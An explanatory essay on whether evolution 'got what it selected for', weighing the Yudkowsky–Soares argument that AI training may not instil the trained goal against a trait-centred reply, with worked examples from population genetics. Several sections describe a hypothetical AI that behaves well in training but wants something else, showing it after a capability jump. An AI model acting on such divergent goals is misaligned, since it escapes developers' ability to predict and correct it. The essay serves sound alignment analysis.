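# Did evolution get what it selected for? Human drives and the prediction of what AI systems will want

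## The argument from evolution and the reply that we got what was selected

The argument from evolution is an analogy that writers on AI safety use to explain why an AI system might not want what its developers trained it to want. Natural selection shaped humans only to pass on their genes, yet people care mostly about other things, and many use contraception. Likewise, developers who train an AI for some goal cannot assume that it will want that goal. The best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. A common reply is that the analogy gets evolution wrong. On this view, evolution selected for mating, hunting, building alliances and the like, and people do want those things, so selecting for X produced creatures that want X.

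### Selection, fitness and training

Natural selection happens when a heritable difference between organisms affects how many descendants they leave. In *The Nature of Natural Selection* (2004), the biologist Douglas Futuyma describes it as "nothing more than a statistical difference in reproductive rate", with no thought or intelligence behind it. He gives the example of a population of bacteria surrounded by lactose, where a mutation that strengthens the enzyme for digesting lactose would leave the population better adapted. Futuyma would like to abolish the slogan "survival of the fittest", partly because surviving to breeding age matters only as a precondition for breeding.

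The fitness of an organism or a gene variant is the expected number of copies of its heritable traits that it leaves in later generations. Modest differences in fitness compound quickly. If one variant leaves three copies of itself per generation and a rival leaves four, and they start out equally common, the rival makes up about 88 percent of the total after seven generations. Inclusive fitness (often "inclusive genetic fitness", or IGF) also counts an organism's effect on the reproduction of relatives who share its genes. A woman's child has a one-half chance of carrying a given variant of hers, and her sister's child has a one-quarter chance. Helping her sister raise two extra children therefore adds as much to her inclusive fitness as having one more child herself.

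An adaptation is a trait that spread because it raised the fitness of its bearers, and the ancestral environment is the conditions in which it spread. The usual example is the human taste for sugar, which spread among people who were often short of calories. Many adaptations are drives, which move a creature to seek something whether or not it can say why.

AI training is broadly similar. A modern AI system is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the network produces an output, and a rule or grader scores it. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it. This process repeats many times. Language models first train on predicting text, and later on producing answers that human raters, other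 models or automatic tests score highly. Engineers do not write a goal into the weights at any point.

Three things in this process need separate names. The score is the number that training pushes up. (Engineers often work with a "loss", which is the same idea with the sign reversed, and push it down.) The rewarded behaviour is the conduct that earned high scores, and the intended goal is what the developers hoped the system would want. The correspondence with evolution runs roughly like this:

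| In evolution | In AI training |
|---|---|
| Fitness | Score |
| Traits that selection favoured | Rewarded behaviour |
| No counterpart | Intended goal |
| Ancestral environment | Training conditions |
| Modern life | A changed setting, unlike the training conditions |

The third row has a gap because natural selection has no mind and therefore no intentions. We can speak of human beings turning out as evolution intended only as a figure of speech.

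### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the standard argument goes as follows.

1. Natural selection optimized the ancestors of human beings for inclusive fitness, over a very long time and for nothing else.
2. It did so by giving them drives, such as hunger, lust and love of their children, whose satisfaction usually went along with fitness in the ancestral environment. It did not give them a desire for fitness itself.
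3. While people lived in roughly those conditions, the difference hardly showed.
4. Once people became clever enough to change their conditions, they used their cleverness to satisfy the drives, often at the expense of fitness. Contraception and artificial sweeteners are the standard cases.
5. AI training resembles natural selection in the relevant way. It pushes up a score by adjusting the insides of a system, and leaves in place whatever insides happen to score well.
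6. So an AI that behaves well in training may want something that merely went along with good behaviour there, and the difference may show only when the system is more capable or its setting has changed.

The argument from evolution does not depend on the AI being stupid or the training being careless. People know that condoms reduce their chances of reproducing, but knowing this does not make them want reproductive fitness.

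### From taste buds to superintelligence

The biological half of the argument is older than its use for AI. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in 1992 that an organism carries out the adaptations it inherited rather than trying to maximize its fitness. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they write that natural selection "cannot directly 'see' an individual organism in a specific situation" and adjust its behaviour to suit.

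Yudkowsky took this up in a November 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago, Yudkowsky writes, taste buds steered people towards sugar and fat, the scarcest and most important foods. The same taste buds now steer people towards ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors ate, and do not respond to the lack of micronutrients in bread. Yudkowsky argues that anyone deliberately maximizing inclusive fitness would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that modern people do whatever would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer band, because nobody calculates that either and hunter-gatherers had no chocolate. The essay is about organisms and does not mention AI.

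A companion piece from the same year, Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter*, asks why selection produced creatures with "a thousand shards of desire" instead of creatures that simply want fitness. A creature that wanted only fitness seems possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that eating helped it reproduce, and it would have no interest in sex with birth control. Part of Yudkowsky's answer is that no human had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. The other part is that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead, and a reward is only useful to such an animal if it is attached to something close at hand. An ape cannot reason that sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat that lasts the winter and allows mating in spring, but an apple can taste good to it. When planning evolved, animals used it to pursue what they already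 found rewarding. Rebuilding their motivational system around fitness would have been a much larger change, and selection proceeds by small ones.

The essay's list of rewards includes eating, scaring off competitors, helping siblings, forming strong alliances and having sex. The reply relies on a similar list. The two sides have agreed from the start about what people want, and Yudkowsky, speaking as a human being, was even pleased with the outcome.

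By 2022 the example had become central to the argument that advanced AI is dangerous. *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe, uses it in two items. Item 16, as worded in MIRI's later edition, is the general claim that training hard on an exact loss function does not create an AI that carries that function inside it and keeps pursuing it in new conditions. Yudkowsky writes that this is what happened with humans and fitness, the only case anyone knows about. Item 15 is about timing. By Yudkowsky's rough estimate, farming arrived some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human takeoff, and even then people did not immediately stop acting in ways that served fitness. They did so later, when a burst of technology, including contraception, overturned many of the old conditions at once. If AI follows the same course, a long record of good behaviour in weaker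 systems gives little assurance about stronger ones.

Yudkowsky also argues that abilities should survive such a change better than goals do. Failed predictions correct a false belief, but nothing corrects a goal that matches the score throughout training and departs from it elsewhere. Soares builds on the same asymmetry in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of fitness, because they could not reason about it. Their descendants can, but they did not switch to pursuing fitness. They "invent condoms", Soares writes, and would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations of fitness. Soares expects AI systems to make a comparable jump in ability, a "sharp left turn", in which their skills carry over to new domains but their good conduct does not.

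By 2024 the argument was familiar enough to be joked about. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist promises empirical evidence and then starts talking about human evolution. The optimist makes a face at the audience, because she had hoped for evidence about AI and has been hearing this analogy for fifteen years.

Yudkowsky and Soares then built the fourth chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on this argument. The chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", and its main example, according to SuperSummary's study guide, is sweetness. Selection in effect trained early humans to seek high-energy food, but they came to like the taste of sweetness rather than chemical energy, so people later invented the sweetener sucralose. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that a small gap between what people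 pursued and what had helped their ancestors became large as technology improved.

The conclusion has grown stronger since 2007, when the claim was that organisms do not pursue fitness. In 2022 the claim was that an AI will not pursue its loss function merely because training optimized for it. The book goes further and calls the link between training and the resulting wants "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle", a line the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). Hanson doubts that we can learn so little from past selection or training, and a reader could reject the book's claim while fully accepting the one from 2007.

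### The reply

The reply is an objection to the first step of the argument, that selection optimized people for fitness. At any time and place, selection favours particular traits, such as a colour, an appetite or a tendency to jealousy, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. A breeder who allows only the palest moths to mate would more naturally be described as selecting for pale moths than for fit ones. The favoured traits also change with circumstances, so that a thick coat helps in one age and hinders in another. The measure stays the same throughout, and on this view people have mistaken it for the target of selection.

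If we treat the traits themselves as the target, human beings look much less like a failure of training. Selection favoured parents who cared for their offspring, and most parents go to great lengths for their children. It favoured sexual jealousy in some circumstances, and people are jealous in those circumstances. Contraception is also a weaker example of failure on this view. The desire for sex was never enough to produce children who survived. It worked alongside desires to have children and to look after them, and people limited their families long before modern contraception. A couple who stop at one child may be weighing the same desires as their ancestors did, in circumstances that favour a smaller family.

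Applied to AI, the reply makes the analogy mildly hopeful. What natural selection favoured kept changing, which left people with competing drives. Developers can keep their criterion fixed, so an AI trained towards one thing ought to be more likely to want it than people are to want any single thing evolution favoured. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay responding to the book's fourth chapter, makes a related case using dogs. It argues that breeders selected dogs for good behaviour in the surroundings where they lived, and that describing dogs as optimized for inclusive fitness is misleading.

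A different reply is often given the same label. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was an enormous success by evolution's measure, since people did not become too clever to reproduce and then die out. This reply accepts that fitness was the target and holds that evolution hit it. The reply about mating and alliances denies that fitness was ever the target, so it would stand even if the human population collapsed.

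Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the observation that many people want children in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement. They agree that people love their families but deny that this amounts to caring about genes: "We care about proxies, like friendship and love and family and children." Someone who makes the reply could accept that sentence except for the word "proxies", which implies that these desires stand in for something else. The dispute is over whether there was anything else.

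### Two readings of the same history

The target of a selection or training process is whatever the process is said to aim at, the X in "train for X". Human beings turned out as trained if evolution's target was whatever traits it selected (the trait reading), but not if its target was fitness (the fitness reading).

The fitness and trait readings differ on whether evolution got what it selected for in a couple who enjoy sex, use contraception for fifteen years and never have a child. On both readings, the couple desire sex because that desire helped their ancestors produce descendants. Contraception stops the desire from having that result, and the couple know this and do not mind. They count as a miss if the target was descendants, as on the fitness reading, but as a hit if it was an appetite for sex, as on the trait reading, because they have that appetite. Interviewing the couple or sequencing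 their genomes would not settle the disagreement.

Whether this disagreement is merely verbal depends on two questions. The first is which reading, if either, correctly describes what natural selection does. The second is which reading would have helped an observer in the ancestral environment, who knew what selection had favoured so far but had never seen a condom or a packet of sweetener, predict what people would do with them. An AI developer is in much the same position as that observer, since she has watched her system in training and has to judge what it will do in a changed setting. The two questions may have different answers, because a description can be accurate about the past and still not help her predict what the system will do.

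## What natural selection selects for, in evolutionary theory

On the trait reading, fitness is a measure of selection, not its target. A population small enough to count illustrates this.

### A hundred moths

Suppose that someone keeps 100 moths and wants paler ones. In this simplified example, one gene controls their colour, with a light variant and a dark variant. Each moth carries two copies of the gene. 36 moths have two light copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. So 120 of the 200 copies are light, a frequency of 0.6.

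The keeper judges by eye which moths are pale enough to breed. All the light moths pass, as do 75 percent of the mixed ones and 50 percent of the dark ones, because a moth's colour also depends a little on how it grew up. Each of the 80 moths that pass contributes 100 egg or sperm cells to the next generation, and each cell carries one copy of the gene.

| Moths | Number | Number that breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
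|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| Mixed | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The light variant now makes up 5,400 of the 8,000 copies, so its frequency has risen from 0.6 to 0.675. A variant's fitness is the number of copies it leaves divided by the number it started with, which is 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45 for the light variant and 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5 for the dark one.

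The keeper was selecting for paleness, and the figures 45 and 32.5 show how much that preference favoured one variant over the other. A weaker preference would have produced a smaller gap, and a preference for dark moths would have reversed it. Under any criterion, the favoured variant would have had higher fitness, because higher fitness means leaving more copies.

Suppose there is no keeper, and birds eat the moths they can see. If the same proportions survive to breed, every number in the table stays the same. Something like this happened to the peppered moth in England. Pale moths were the norm while their wings hid them from birds. Dark moths spread where factory soot blackened the surroundings, and pale moths came back when the air cleared. On the trait reading, selection favoured pale wings, then dark, then pale again, and fitness measured how strongly it did so each time.

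The philosopher Steven Kimbrough (1980) reached a similar view in *The concepts of fitness and selection in evolutionary biology* while answering the charge that the theory of evolution is circular. He compared four definitions of fitness and argued that each one works as a measure of the intensity of selection. That would explain why biologists can state the basic theory without mentioning fitness. Darwin did so when he argued that if organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, not all of them can reproduce, and some variations help, then the population will change. Darwin later took up the phrase "survival of the fittest" from Herbert Spencer.

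### The Price equation

A formula that George Price published in 1970 gives the same result in one step, and it applies far beyond moths. In its simplest form it reads:

change in average p = Cov(w, p) ÷ average w

Here w is an individual's fitness and p is the share of its gene copies that are the variant in question, so p is 1 for a light moth, 0.5 for a mixed one and 0 for a dark one. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

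Counting the moths that fail to breed, a light moth contributes 100 cells on average, a mixed one 75 and a dark one 50. The average over the whole population is 80. The average of w times p is 0.36 × 100 × 1 + 0.48 × 75 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 50 × 0 = 54. The product of the averages is 80 × 0.6 = 48. The covariance is therefore 6, and 6 ÷ 80 = 0.075, exactly the rise from 0.6 to 0.675. (The full equation has another term, for cases in which parents do not pass on a fair sample of their genes. It is zero here because the mixed moths pass on both variants equally.)

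This formula gives some support to both readings. The p can stand for any heritable trait in any species, and its average is what changes, which fits the trait reading. But w appears whatever p stands for, and selection does not change the average of a trait that does not covary with w, which fits the other reading. The equation describes the change without determining which of the two quantities should be called the target.

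### Selection of and selection for

The covariance also doesn't distinguish a trait that affects reproduction from one that is merely inherited with it. Suppose the light variant gives moths slightly shorter antennae as well as paler wings. Each moth then has the same p for short antennae as for pale wings, so the covariance is again 6 and the frequency of short antennae rises by the same 0.075, even though the keeper has never looked at the moths' antennae.

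In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* from selection *for*. There is selection *of* whatever becomes more common through natural selection. There is selection *for* a trait only if having it causes organisms in that population to reproduce more successfully. In the moths, there was selection *of* short antennae and selection *for* pale wings.

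Sober's best-known illustration is a child's toy. *From Toys to Games*, an essay against picturing natural selection as a filter, describes the toy as containing balls of different sizes and colours and four platforms with holes that get smaller from the top platform to the bottom one. Shaking the toy sends the smallest balls to the bottom. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, the toy has selected green balls, but it has selected them for being small. They would have fallen just as far if they had been red.

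The 2010 article is a reply to Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* that a mindless process cannot favour one of two traits that always occur together. For example, every animal whose heart pumps blood also has a heart that makes thumping noises. Sober agrees that observing such a population would not separate the two traits. However, an experimenter could muffle the noise without affecting the pumping, or stop the pumping and keep the noise, and then see which animals did badly. Geneticists do much the same when they disable one of two genes that are normally inherited together. The experimenter has a mind, but the causal fact that the experiment uncovers was already there. The same method would work on the keeper's moths. Painting a dark moth pale would allow it to breed, while trimming its antennae would make no difference.

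This kind of test is hard to apply to fitness. Nobody can raise a moth's fitness while leaving its colour, health and surroundings unchanged, because its fitness depends on them. This supports the trait reading, at least as a matter of definition. Paleness caused the moths to breed, and their fitness sums up how much paleness and everything else about them could be expected to help them do so.

Philosophers do not all accept this. Some define natural selection by differences in fitness, meaning an organism's overall ability to survive and reproduce. Ciprian Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, argues that such definitions miss real cases of selection. One case, from Sober, is a population with two types, one prone to disease and the other prone to being eaten. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 of each, that disease kills 30 of the first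 type and 10 of the second, and that predators kill 10 of the first and 30 of the second. Sixty of each survive, and their fitness is the same, so by a fitness-centered definition there was no selection. But resistance to disease saved some animals and resistance to predators saved others, so there was selection for both, and the two effects cancelled out.

Something close to this happens in the laboratory. In a 2004 study of the water boatman, an insect whose males have a broad, claw-like segment on their front legs, Candolin found that a larger segment was a disadvantage when males competed for females, but a larger body was an advantage. Since larger males also tended to have larger segments, there was no net selection on segment size. Jeler still wants to keep the concept of fitness. Biologists need to know the differences in fitness to work out how a population will change, because a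 list of the traits that help or hinder does not show their combined effect.

### Fisher's theorem

In 1930, R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, published a result that should support the fitness reading. He called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, the rate at which selection increases a population's average fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the part of the variation in fitness that comes from adding up the separate effects of the gene variants. A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that selection can never lower average fitness.

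The moth example fits this rule. Each light copy adds 25 to a moth's expected contribution, so all the variation between the three kinds is additive. The three kinds lie 20 above, 5 below and 30 below the average of 80, so the variance is 0.36 × 20² + 0.48 × 5² + 0.16 × 30² = 300. Because the moths' generations are separate, we divide the variance by average fitness, which gives an increase of 300 ÷ 80 = 3.75. If the keeper's standards stay the same, the next generation will have an average fitness of 83.75.

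Now suppose the keeper starts to prefer dark moths and reverses the percentages. Average fitness immediately drops to 66.25, because most of the gene copies are now the kind the keeper disfavours. With random mating, it rises to about 70.4 after one generation. The theorem held and fitness rose within each period, but the moths became paler in the first and darker in the second. Knowing that fitness would increase was not enough to predict their colour without also knowing the keeper's preferences.

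Another problem is that the theorem covers only part of the change in average fitness. Alan Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, separates the parts using numerical examples taken from two mathematical geneticists, Warren Ewens and Sabin Lessard. In one example, 20 percent of a population have two copies of a useful variant, 40 percent have one and 40 percent have none, with fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. Selection raises average fitness by 0.0114 in the first year. Mating then reshuffles the variants into new pairs, which happens to lower average fitness by 0.0041, so the actual rise is only about 0.0074.

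Average fitness also changes with circumstances, which include the other members of the population. Grafen models the hawk-dove game, in which some animals fight over food and others back down. Fighters do well when they are rare and badly when they are common. If the population size is held constant, average fitness cannot change, so worsening circumstances exactly cancel the positive contribution that selection makes each year.

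Grafen thinks this is right. Natural selection has no foresight, so a measure of its effect should cover only what happens at the moment it acts. On that understanding, selection always improves fitness, even if other things then cancel the improvement. The philosopher Jonathan Birch disagrees in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. Selection changes how common the variants are, which often changes what each variant does for its bearers. Birch counts those later changes as effects of selection too, so he thinks the quantity in the theorem, which is never negative, measures only part of what selection causes. On both views, the theorem doesn't show that a population will end up fitter than it began.

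### Trees and toxins

Sometimes it ends up less fit through selection alone. Imagine bushes that put most of their energy into fruit, and a mutant that grows a trunk. The trunk is expensive, but it lets the mutant shade its neighbours and take their water and nutrients. With made-up numbers of offspring, the situation might look like this:

| | Surrounded by bushes | Surrounded by trees |
|---|---|---|
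| A bush leaves | 100 | 20 |
| A tree leaves | 120 | 60 |

A tree has more offspring than a bush whatever its neighbours are, so trees spread. As they do, the average number of offspring falls from 100 to 75 when half the plants are trees, and to 60 when all of them are. Selection alone causes this 40 percent drop. Biologists call such selection frequency-dependent, because the value of a trait depends on how common it is. They have studied such cases for more than fifty years, and Birch reports that average fitness does not reliably increase in them and is rarely at its maximum when the population settles.

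In some bacteria, the direction of selection keeps reversing. Some of them make a toxin and an antidote that protects them from it. Each takes energy to make, but while most of the neighbours have no antidote, the benefit of killing them outweighs the energy used, and the toxin-makers take over. Once all the remaining bacteria are immune, the toxin kills none of them and wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote do better. When these have replaced the toxin-makers, the antidote also wastes energy, and bacteria that make neither do best. Because these have no protection, making the toxin becomes an advantage again.

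The trees show that selection does not make a population as fit as it could be, so the claim that "evolution optimized the species for fitness" is false in its most natural sense. The bacteria make it hard to name a single trait as the target, because selection favours the toxin at one stage and opposes it at the next. In both examples, the variant that spread at each stage was the one that was then leaving more copies than its rivals.

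### Traits do not come out of a hat

Defenders of the fitness reading argue that the moth example works only because a keeper is in charge. A keeper could pick "light" or "dark" at random each spring and arrange the breeding to match, and each variant's fitness would follow from that choice. In the wild, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. When soot settles on the trees, birds find pale moths more easily, so dark moths leave more offspring and darkness spreads. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the explanation is different. Wild moths darken when darkness helps them survive and reproduce, which makes survival and reproduction a better candidate for the target than any colour. If their colour changed with no relation to how well they survived, the target could be described only as light or dark.

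This is a good objection, and a defender of the trait reading cannot answer it by pointing to the equations. A list of the colours that selection has favoured so far does not explain why it favoured them in that order. We can explain the order by fitness if we also know how soot affected which moths the birds ate.

We can take the objection further. Selection favours long fur in a cold climate, and short fur if the climate warms. But the trait "long fur in the cold, short fur in the heat" does well in both, and mammals that grow a winter coat have a version of it. We could add clauses for drought, a new predator, and everything else that might ever happen to the animal. Selection would favour the resulting conditional trait in all circumstances, and a shorter name for it would be "does whatever leaves the most descendants". So the difference between selecting for traits and selecting for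 fitness is partly a matter of how many circumstances we include in the description of the trait.

No real animal has adaptations for every environment. Each adaptation takes resources to build and maintain, and those that go unused decay, because mutations damage them and selection does not remove the mutations. A species that has lived in the cold for long enough loses its adaptations to heat. Nor can any real animal work out by reasoning how to leave the most descendants in every situation. A dragonfly would need a much larger brain to do that, and it could not live as a dragonfly with one. Even in humans, such reasoning would have gone wrong often enough, for most of our history, that a few fixed desires probably served better.

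If this is right, evolution could not have selected for fitness instead of particular traits, because selection for fitness works by favouring traits that are advantageous in the conditions of the time. It leaves behind creatures equipped for those conditions. Supporters of the trait reading can accept that the rule never changed and still make the important point that the traits it favoured did, often to the point of reversal. If selection has pushed a lineage first one way and then the other, it has not steadily favoured any single way of behaving, and it would be surprising if the lineage had ended up with a single motive.

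### Do organisms maximize their inclusive fitness?

A stronger case for the fitness reading comes from the study of animal behaviour. Biologists in that field routinely assume that an animal will act as if it were trying to maximize its fitness, and then work out, for example, how many eggs it should lay. The trees do not refute this assumption, because it is about individuals. Each tree is doing as well as it can given that its neighbours are also trees, although they would all do better if they were all bushes.

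Grafen has spent many years trying to give this assumption a proper mathematical foundation, in a project known as Formal Darwinism. (His article on Fisher's theorem leaves the question aside and defends only the more modest claim that selection improves fitness.) The project connects the Price equation with the mathematics that economists use for a person choosing the best of several options. Birch sets out the four connections, or links, that Grafen proved, and the moths can illustrate them:

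- If every individual is already doing the best thing available, selection has nothing to work on and no possible newcomer would spread. The keeper's moths reach this state when all of them are pale.
- If all individuals fall equally short, selection again has nothing to work on, but a better type would spread if it appeared. A population made up entirely of dark moths is in this position.
- If individuals differ in how well they do, each gene variant changes in frequency according to its covariance with success. This is the step from 0.6 to 0.675.
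- If selection has nothing to work on and no possible newcomer would spread, then every individual is doing the best thing available.

In the basic version, success means an individual's own expected number of offspring relative to the average. For cases where relatives help or harm one another, Grafen proved the links for inclusive fitness. On his broad interpretation, which Birch quotes, selection always shifts the frequencies of gene variants towards greater inclusive fitness, and once no feasible mutation can spread, individuals act in ways that maximize it.

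Birch accepts the proofs but doubts the interpretation. His main objection is that the special state in which nothing can spread is not the state in which populations actually stop changing. His example is the sickle-cell gene, one copy of which protects against malaria while two copies cause serious anaemia. Where malaria is common, the variant settles at a steady frequency, but the population is not in the special state because it keeps producing some people with anaemia and some without protection, who are less fit than they could be. A population can also be in the special state and still change. Suppose that everyone carried one copy of each of two variants, and that this was the best combination. Half of the next generation would still inherit some other combination.

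The links also do not show that small improvements add up. In cycles like that of the toxin-producing bacteria, each type beats the one before it, but none brings the population closer to a best design. Birch points out that the links hold at every step of such a cycle, just as they do when a population improves steadily, so they cannot be used to work out which kind of case is common. They also assume that there is no mutation and, for the most part, that the value of a trait does not depend on how many others have it.

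A rival defence, which Peter Hammerstein calls the streetcar theory, allows for mutation. A population may make several temporary stops because of the details of its genetics, but in the long run mutations overcome these obstacles, and at the final stop each individual is doing the best it can given what the others do. Birch replies that this requires conditions to stay the same for long enough, which no theorem can guarantee. He accepts that some traits come close to the best available, and suggests asking what conditions allowed it in those cases. Whether a particular trait maximizes fitness then has to be settled by evidence about that trait, because no general law can answer it in advance.

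The outcome of this argument matters less to the dispute about human beings than one might expect. Behavioural biologists assume only that animals behave as if they were trying to maximize inclusive fitness, including animals that have no idea what a descendant is. If Grafen were right about everything, it would follow that our ancestors tended to behave this way under the conditions in which they evolved. They could still have wanted only food, sex, allies and the safety of their children. The argument from evolution requires both that our ancestors' behaviour served fitness and that they desired other things.

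The theory does bear on the first step of that argument, the claim that selection optimized our ancestors for inclusive fitness and nothing else. The claim is correct if "optimized" means that selection favoured the heritable differences that went with leaving more copies, whatever else those differences did. It is too strong if the word means that selection maximized fitness, or even that it made the population fitter over time. The opposite claim, that selection targeted particular traits and never fitness, is true of the keeper's moths, because the keeper wanted pale ones. It is harder to defend for wild moths, because nobody chose their colour, and it changed whenever the colour of the trees did.

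Fitness explains why the favoured trait changes, while the trait better describes what selection favours at a particular time. For example, selection favoured a taste for sweet things while calories were scarce. Where sugar is cheap and overeating does harm, selection may stop favouring that taste or begin to oppose it, because the taste may no longer increase fitness. But selection needs many generations to remove a taste that almost everyone has, and until then people go on liking sugar.

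## Whether naming the selected trait predicts anything new

An observer in the ancestral environment who saw that her neighbours liked sweet things, and knew how slowly selection removes a taste, could have predicted that their distant descendants would like them too. She could have done this without deciding whether evolution's target was the taste or the fitness that came with it. The trait reading, which says the target was the taste, helps with prediction only if it would have let her predict something more.

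The example of the moths and their keeper comes from Kaj Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), which argues for the trait reading. One reader replied that you could say evolution selected for having two eyeballs, and then observe that people have two eyeballs. The reader could not see what it would mean for this view of evolution to make a false prediction.

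### Two eyeballs

A reader may worry that the trait reading is circular. Traits that selection favours strongly for long enough spread to most people. If we define evolution's target as whatever selection favoured, then "evolution got its target" is true of humans, and it would still be true if they had turned out completely different.

In the comments on Sotala's essay, a critic pointed out that a man could have hundreds of children by donating sperm, yet hardly any man tries to. Sotala answered that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so evolution did not select for donating, and that this is enough to explain why men don't do it. That may well be right. But if men had queued outside sperm banks, someone could have answered just as easily that evolution selected for wanting children, so this kind of explanation could not have predicted which would happen.

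Biologists have long faced a similar complaint about "survival of the fittest". If the fittest are the organisms that leave the most offspring, the slogan means only that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. The biologist Conrad Waddington agreed that the principle is a tautology, in a passage that *Success is nonrandom* (2018) quotes and disputes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists themselves have often reinforced the complaint.

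The best-known answer is to define fitness by an organism's prospects rather than its results. *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (Mills and Beatty, 1979) proposed that an organism's fitness is its propensity to survive and reproduce in a particular environment. Pence and Ramsey credit Robert Brandon with introducing the same idea a year earlier. A propensity is a tendency that something has because of its physical make-up. Salt, for example, has a propensity to dissolve in water even if it never gets wet. Suppose that identical twins grow up in the same surroundings, and lightning kills one before it can breed while the other goes on to have offspring. The propensity account treats the twins as equally fit, whereas a count of offspring would make the survivor fitter. They had the same make-up and the same environment, so the difference in their offspring was due to luck.

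Suppose a dark moth on sooty trees has a 60 percent chance of surviving to breed and a pale moth has a 40 percent chance. If we pick one of each, the chance that the pale moth survives and the dark one dies is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. So the fitter moth is sometimes the one that dies, which would be impossible if "fitter" just meant "survived".

This answer is incomplete. *Fitness as a Function* objects that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains why something dissolves, and at best points to an explanation. Likewise, we learn nothing new about moths from the statement that those with a better chance of surviving usually survive more often. To make a prediction that could turn out wrong, a biologist has to estimate those chances from something other than the list of survivors. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, quoted in *Tautology 5a the issues*, thought this was possible because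 some traits are better designs for a new environment by an engineer's standards. An engineer who knows that the bark is black and that birds hunt by sight can predict that dark moths will do better. If the birds turn out to hunt by smell, the prediction fails.

In *Two Faces of Fitness*, Sober (2001) says that fitness both describes how an organism relates to its surroundings and serves as a number that biologists use to predict how a population will change. The charge of circularity fails when a biologist works out the number from the description, as Gould's engineer does.

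The trait reading can avoid this problem in a similar way. The observer could name a trait in advance, based on how it helped the people who had it. For example, parents who cared for their children raised more of them, so selection favoured caring for children. She could then predict that people will probably care for their children in cities too. That prediction could have been false, because for all she knew, people might need to grow up among forty relatives to become attached to a baby, and city-dwellers might have lost interest in babies. The reader who raised the eyeball example suggested something similar, that perhaps the real finding is that modern people still value the many things their ancestors valued, although they live so differently.

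The finding is real, but it does not favour the trait reading, because the argument from evolution also assumes that the old drives persist. The trait reading adds something only if it helps an observer predict what those drives will lead people to do.

### Sweetness or calories

To do that, she has to decide what each drive is for, and knowing what it did for people's ancestors is of limited help. Those ancestors needed the calories in fruit to survive, and fruit would have fed them just as well without its sweetness, which suggests calling the trait "gets calories". But they got those calories through a taste for sweetness, which suggests calling it "eats sweet things". Both descriptions are true of the ancestral environment.

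Watching people eat might not settle the matter either. Suppose the observer thinks one of her neighbours has either a drive for sweetness or a drive for calories, and gives the two hypotheses odds of 1:1. She then watches him choose 1,000 meals. In this simplified world, the sweetest food on offer always has the most calories, so both drives would lead him to the same choices.

After each meal, she divides the probability of his choice under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second, then multiplies the odds by the result. The result is always 1, so after a thousand meals the odds are still 1:1.

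Suppose someone offers him a sweet drink that he knows has no calories. He would choose it with probability 0.9 if he has a drive for sweetness and 0.1 if he has a drive for calories. He chooses it, so the odds move to 9:1 in favour of sweetness, and the observer has learned more about his drive from this one drink than from a thousand meals. If he had refused it, the odds would have moved to 1:9.

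Whether she could predict his choice depends on what she knew just before he made it. At that point, her probability that he would take the drink was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so her guess would have been no better than a coin toss.

People eagerly ate fatty meat, which is high in calories but not sweet, so a careful observer could have ruled out a drive for sweetness alone. But a man who likes both sweet and fatty food might choose the same meals as a man who wants calories, and the observer then couldn't tell the two drives apart by what the men ate.

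She could also choose a broader or narrower description. If the sweetest food was always ripe fruit, and eating it always helped people to have descendants, all of the following descriptions fit the 1,000 meals equally well:

| Description of the selected trait | Sweet drink with no calories | Bland paste full of calories |
|---|---|---|
| Eats ripe fruit | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Eats sweet things | Drinks it | Refuses it |
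| Gets calories | Refuses it | Eats it |
| Does whatever leaves the most descendants | Refuses it | Eats it if food is short |

Once people have accepted the drink, a supporter of the trait reading can pick "eats sweet things" as the trait and conclude that evolution got what it selected for. If people had refused the drink and eaten the paste, the supporter could have picked "gets calories" and reached the same conclusion. So the circularity can return even when someone sincerely tries to name the trait by its causal role, because several names fit that role and they choose between them based on the new behaviour.

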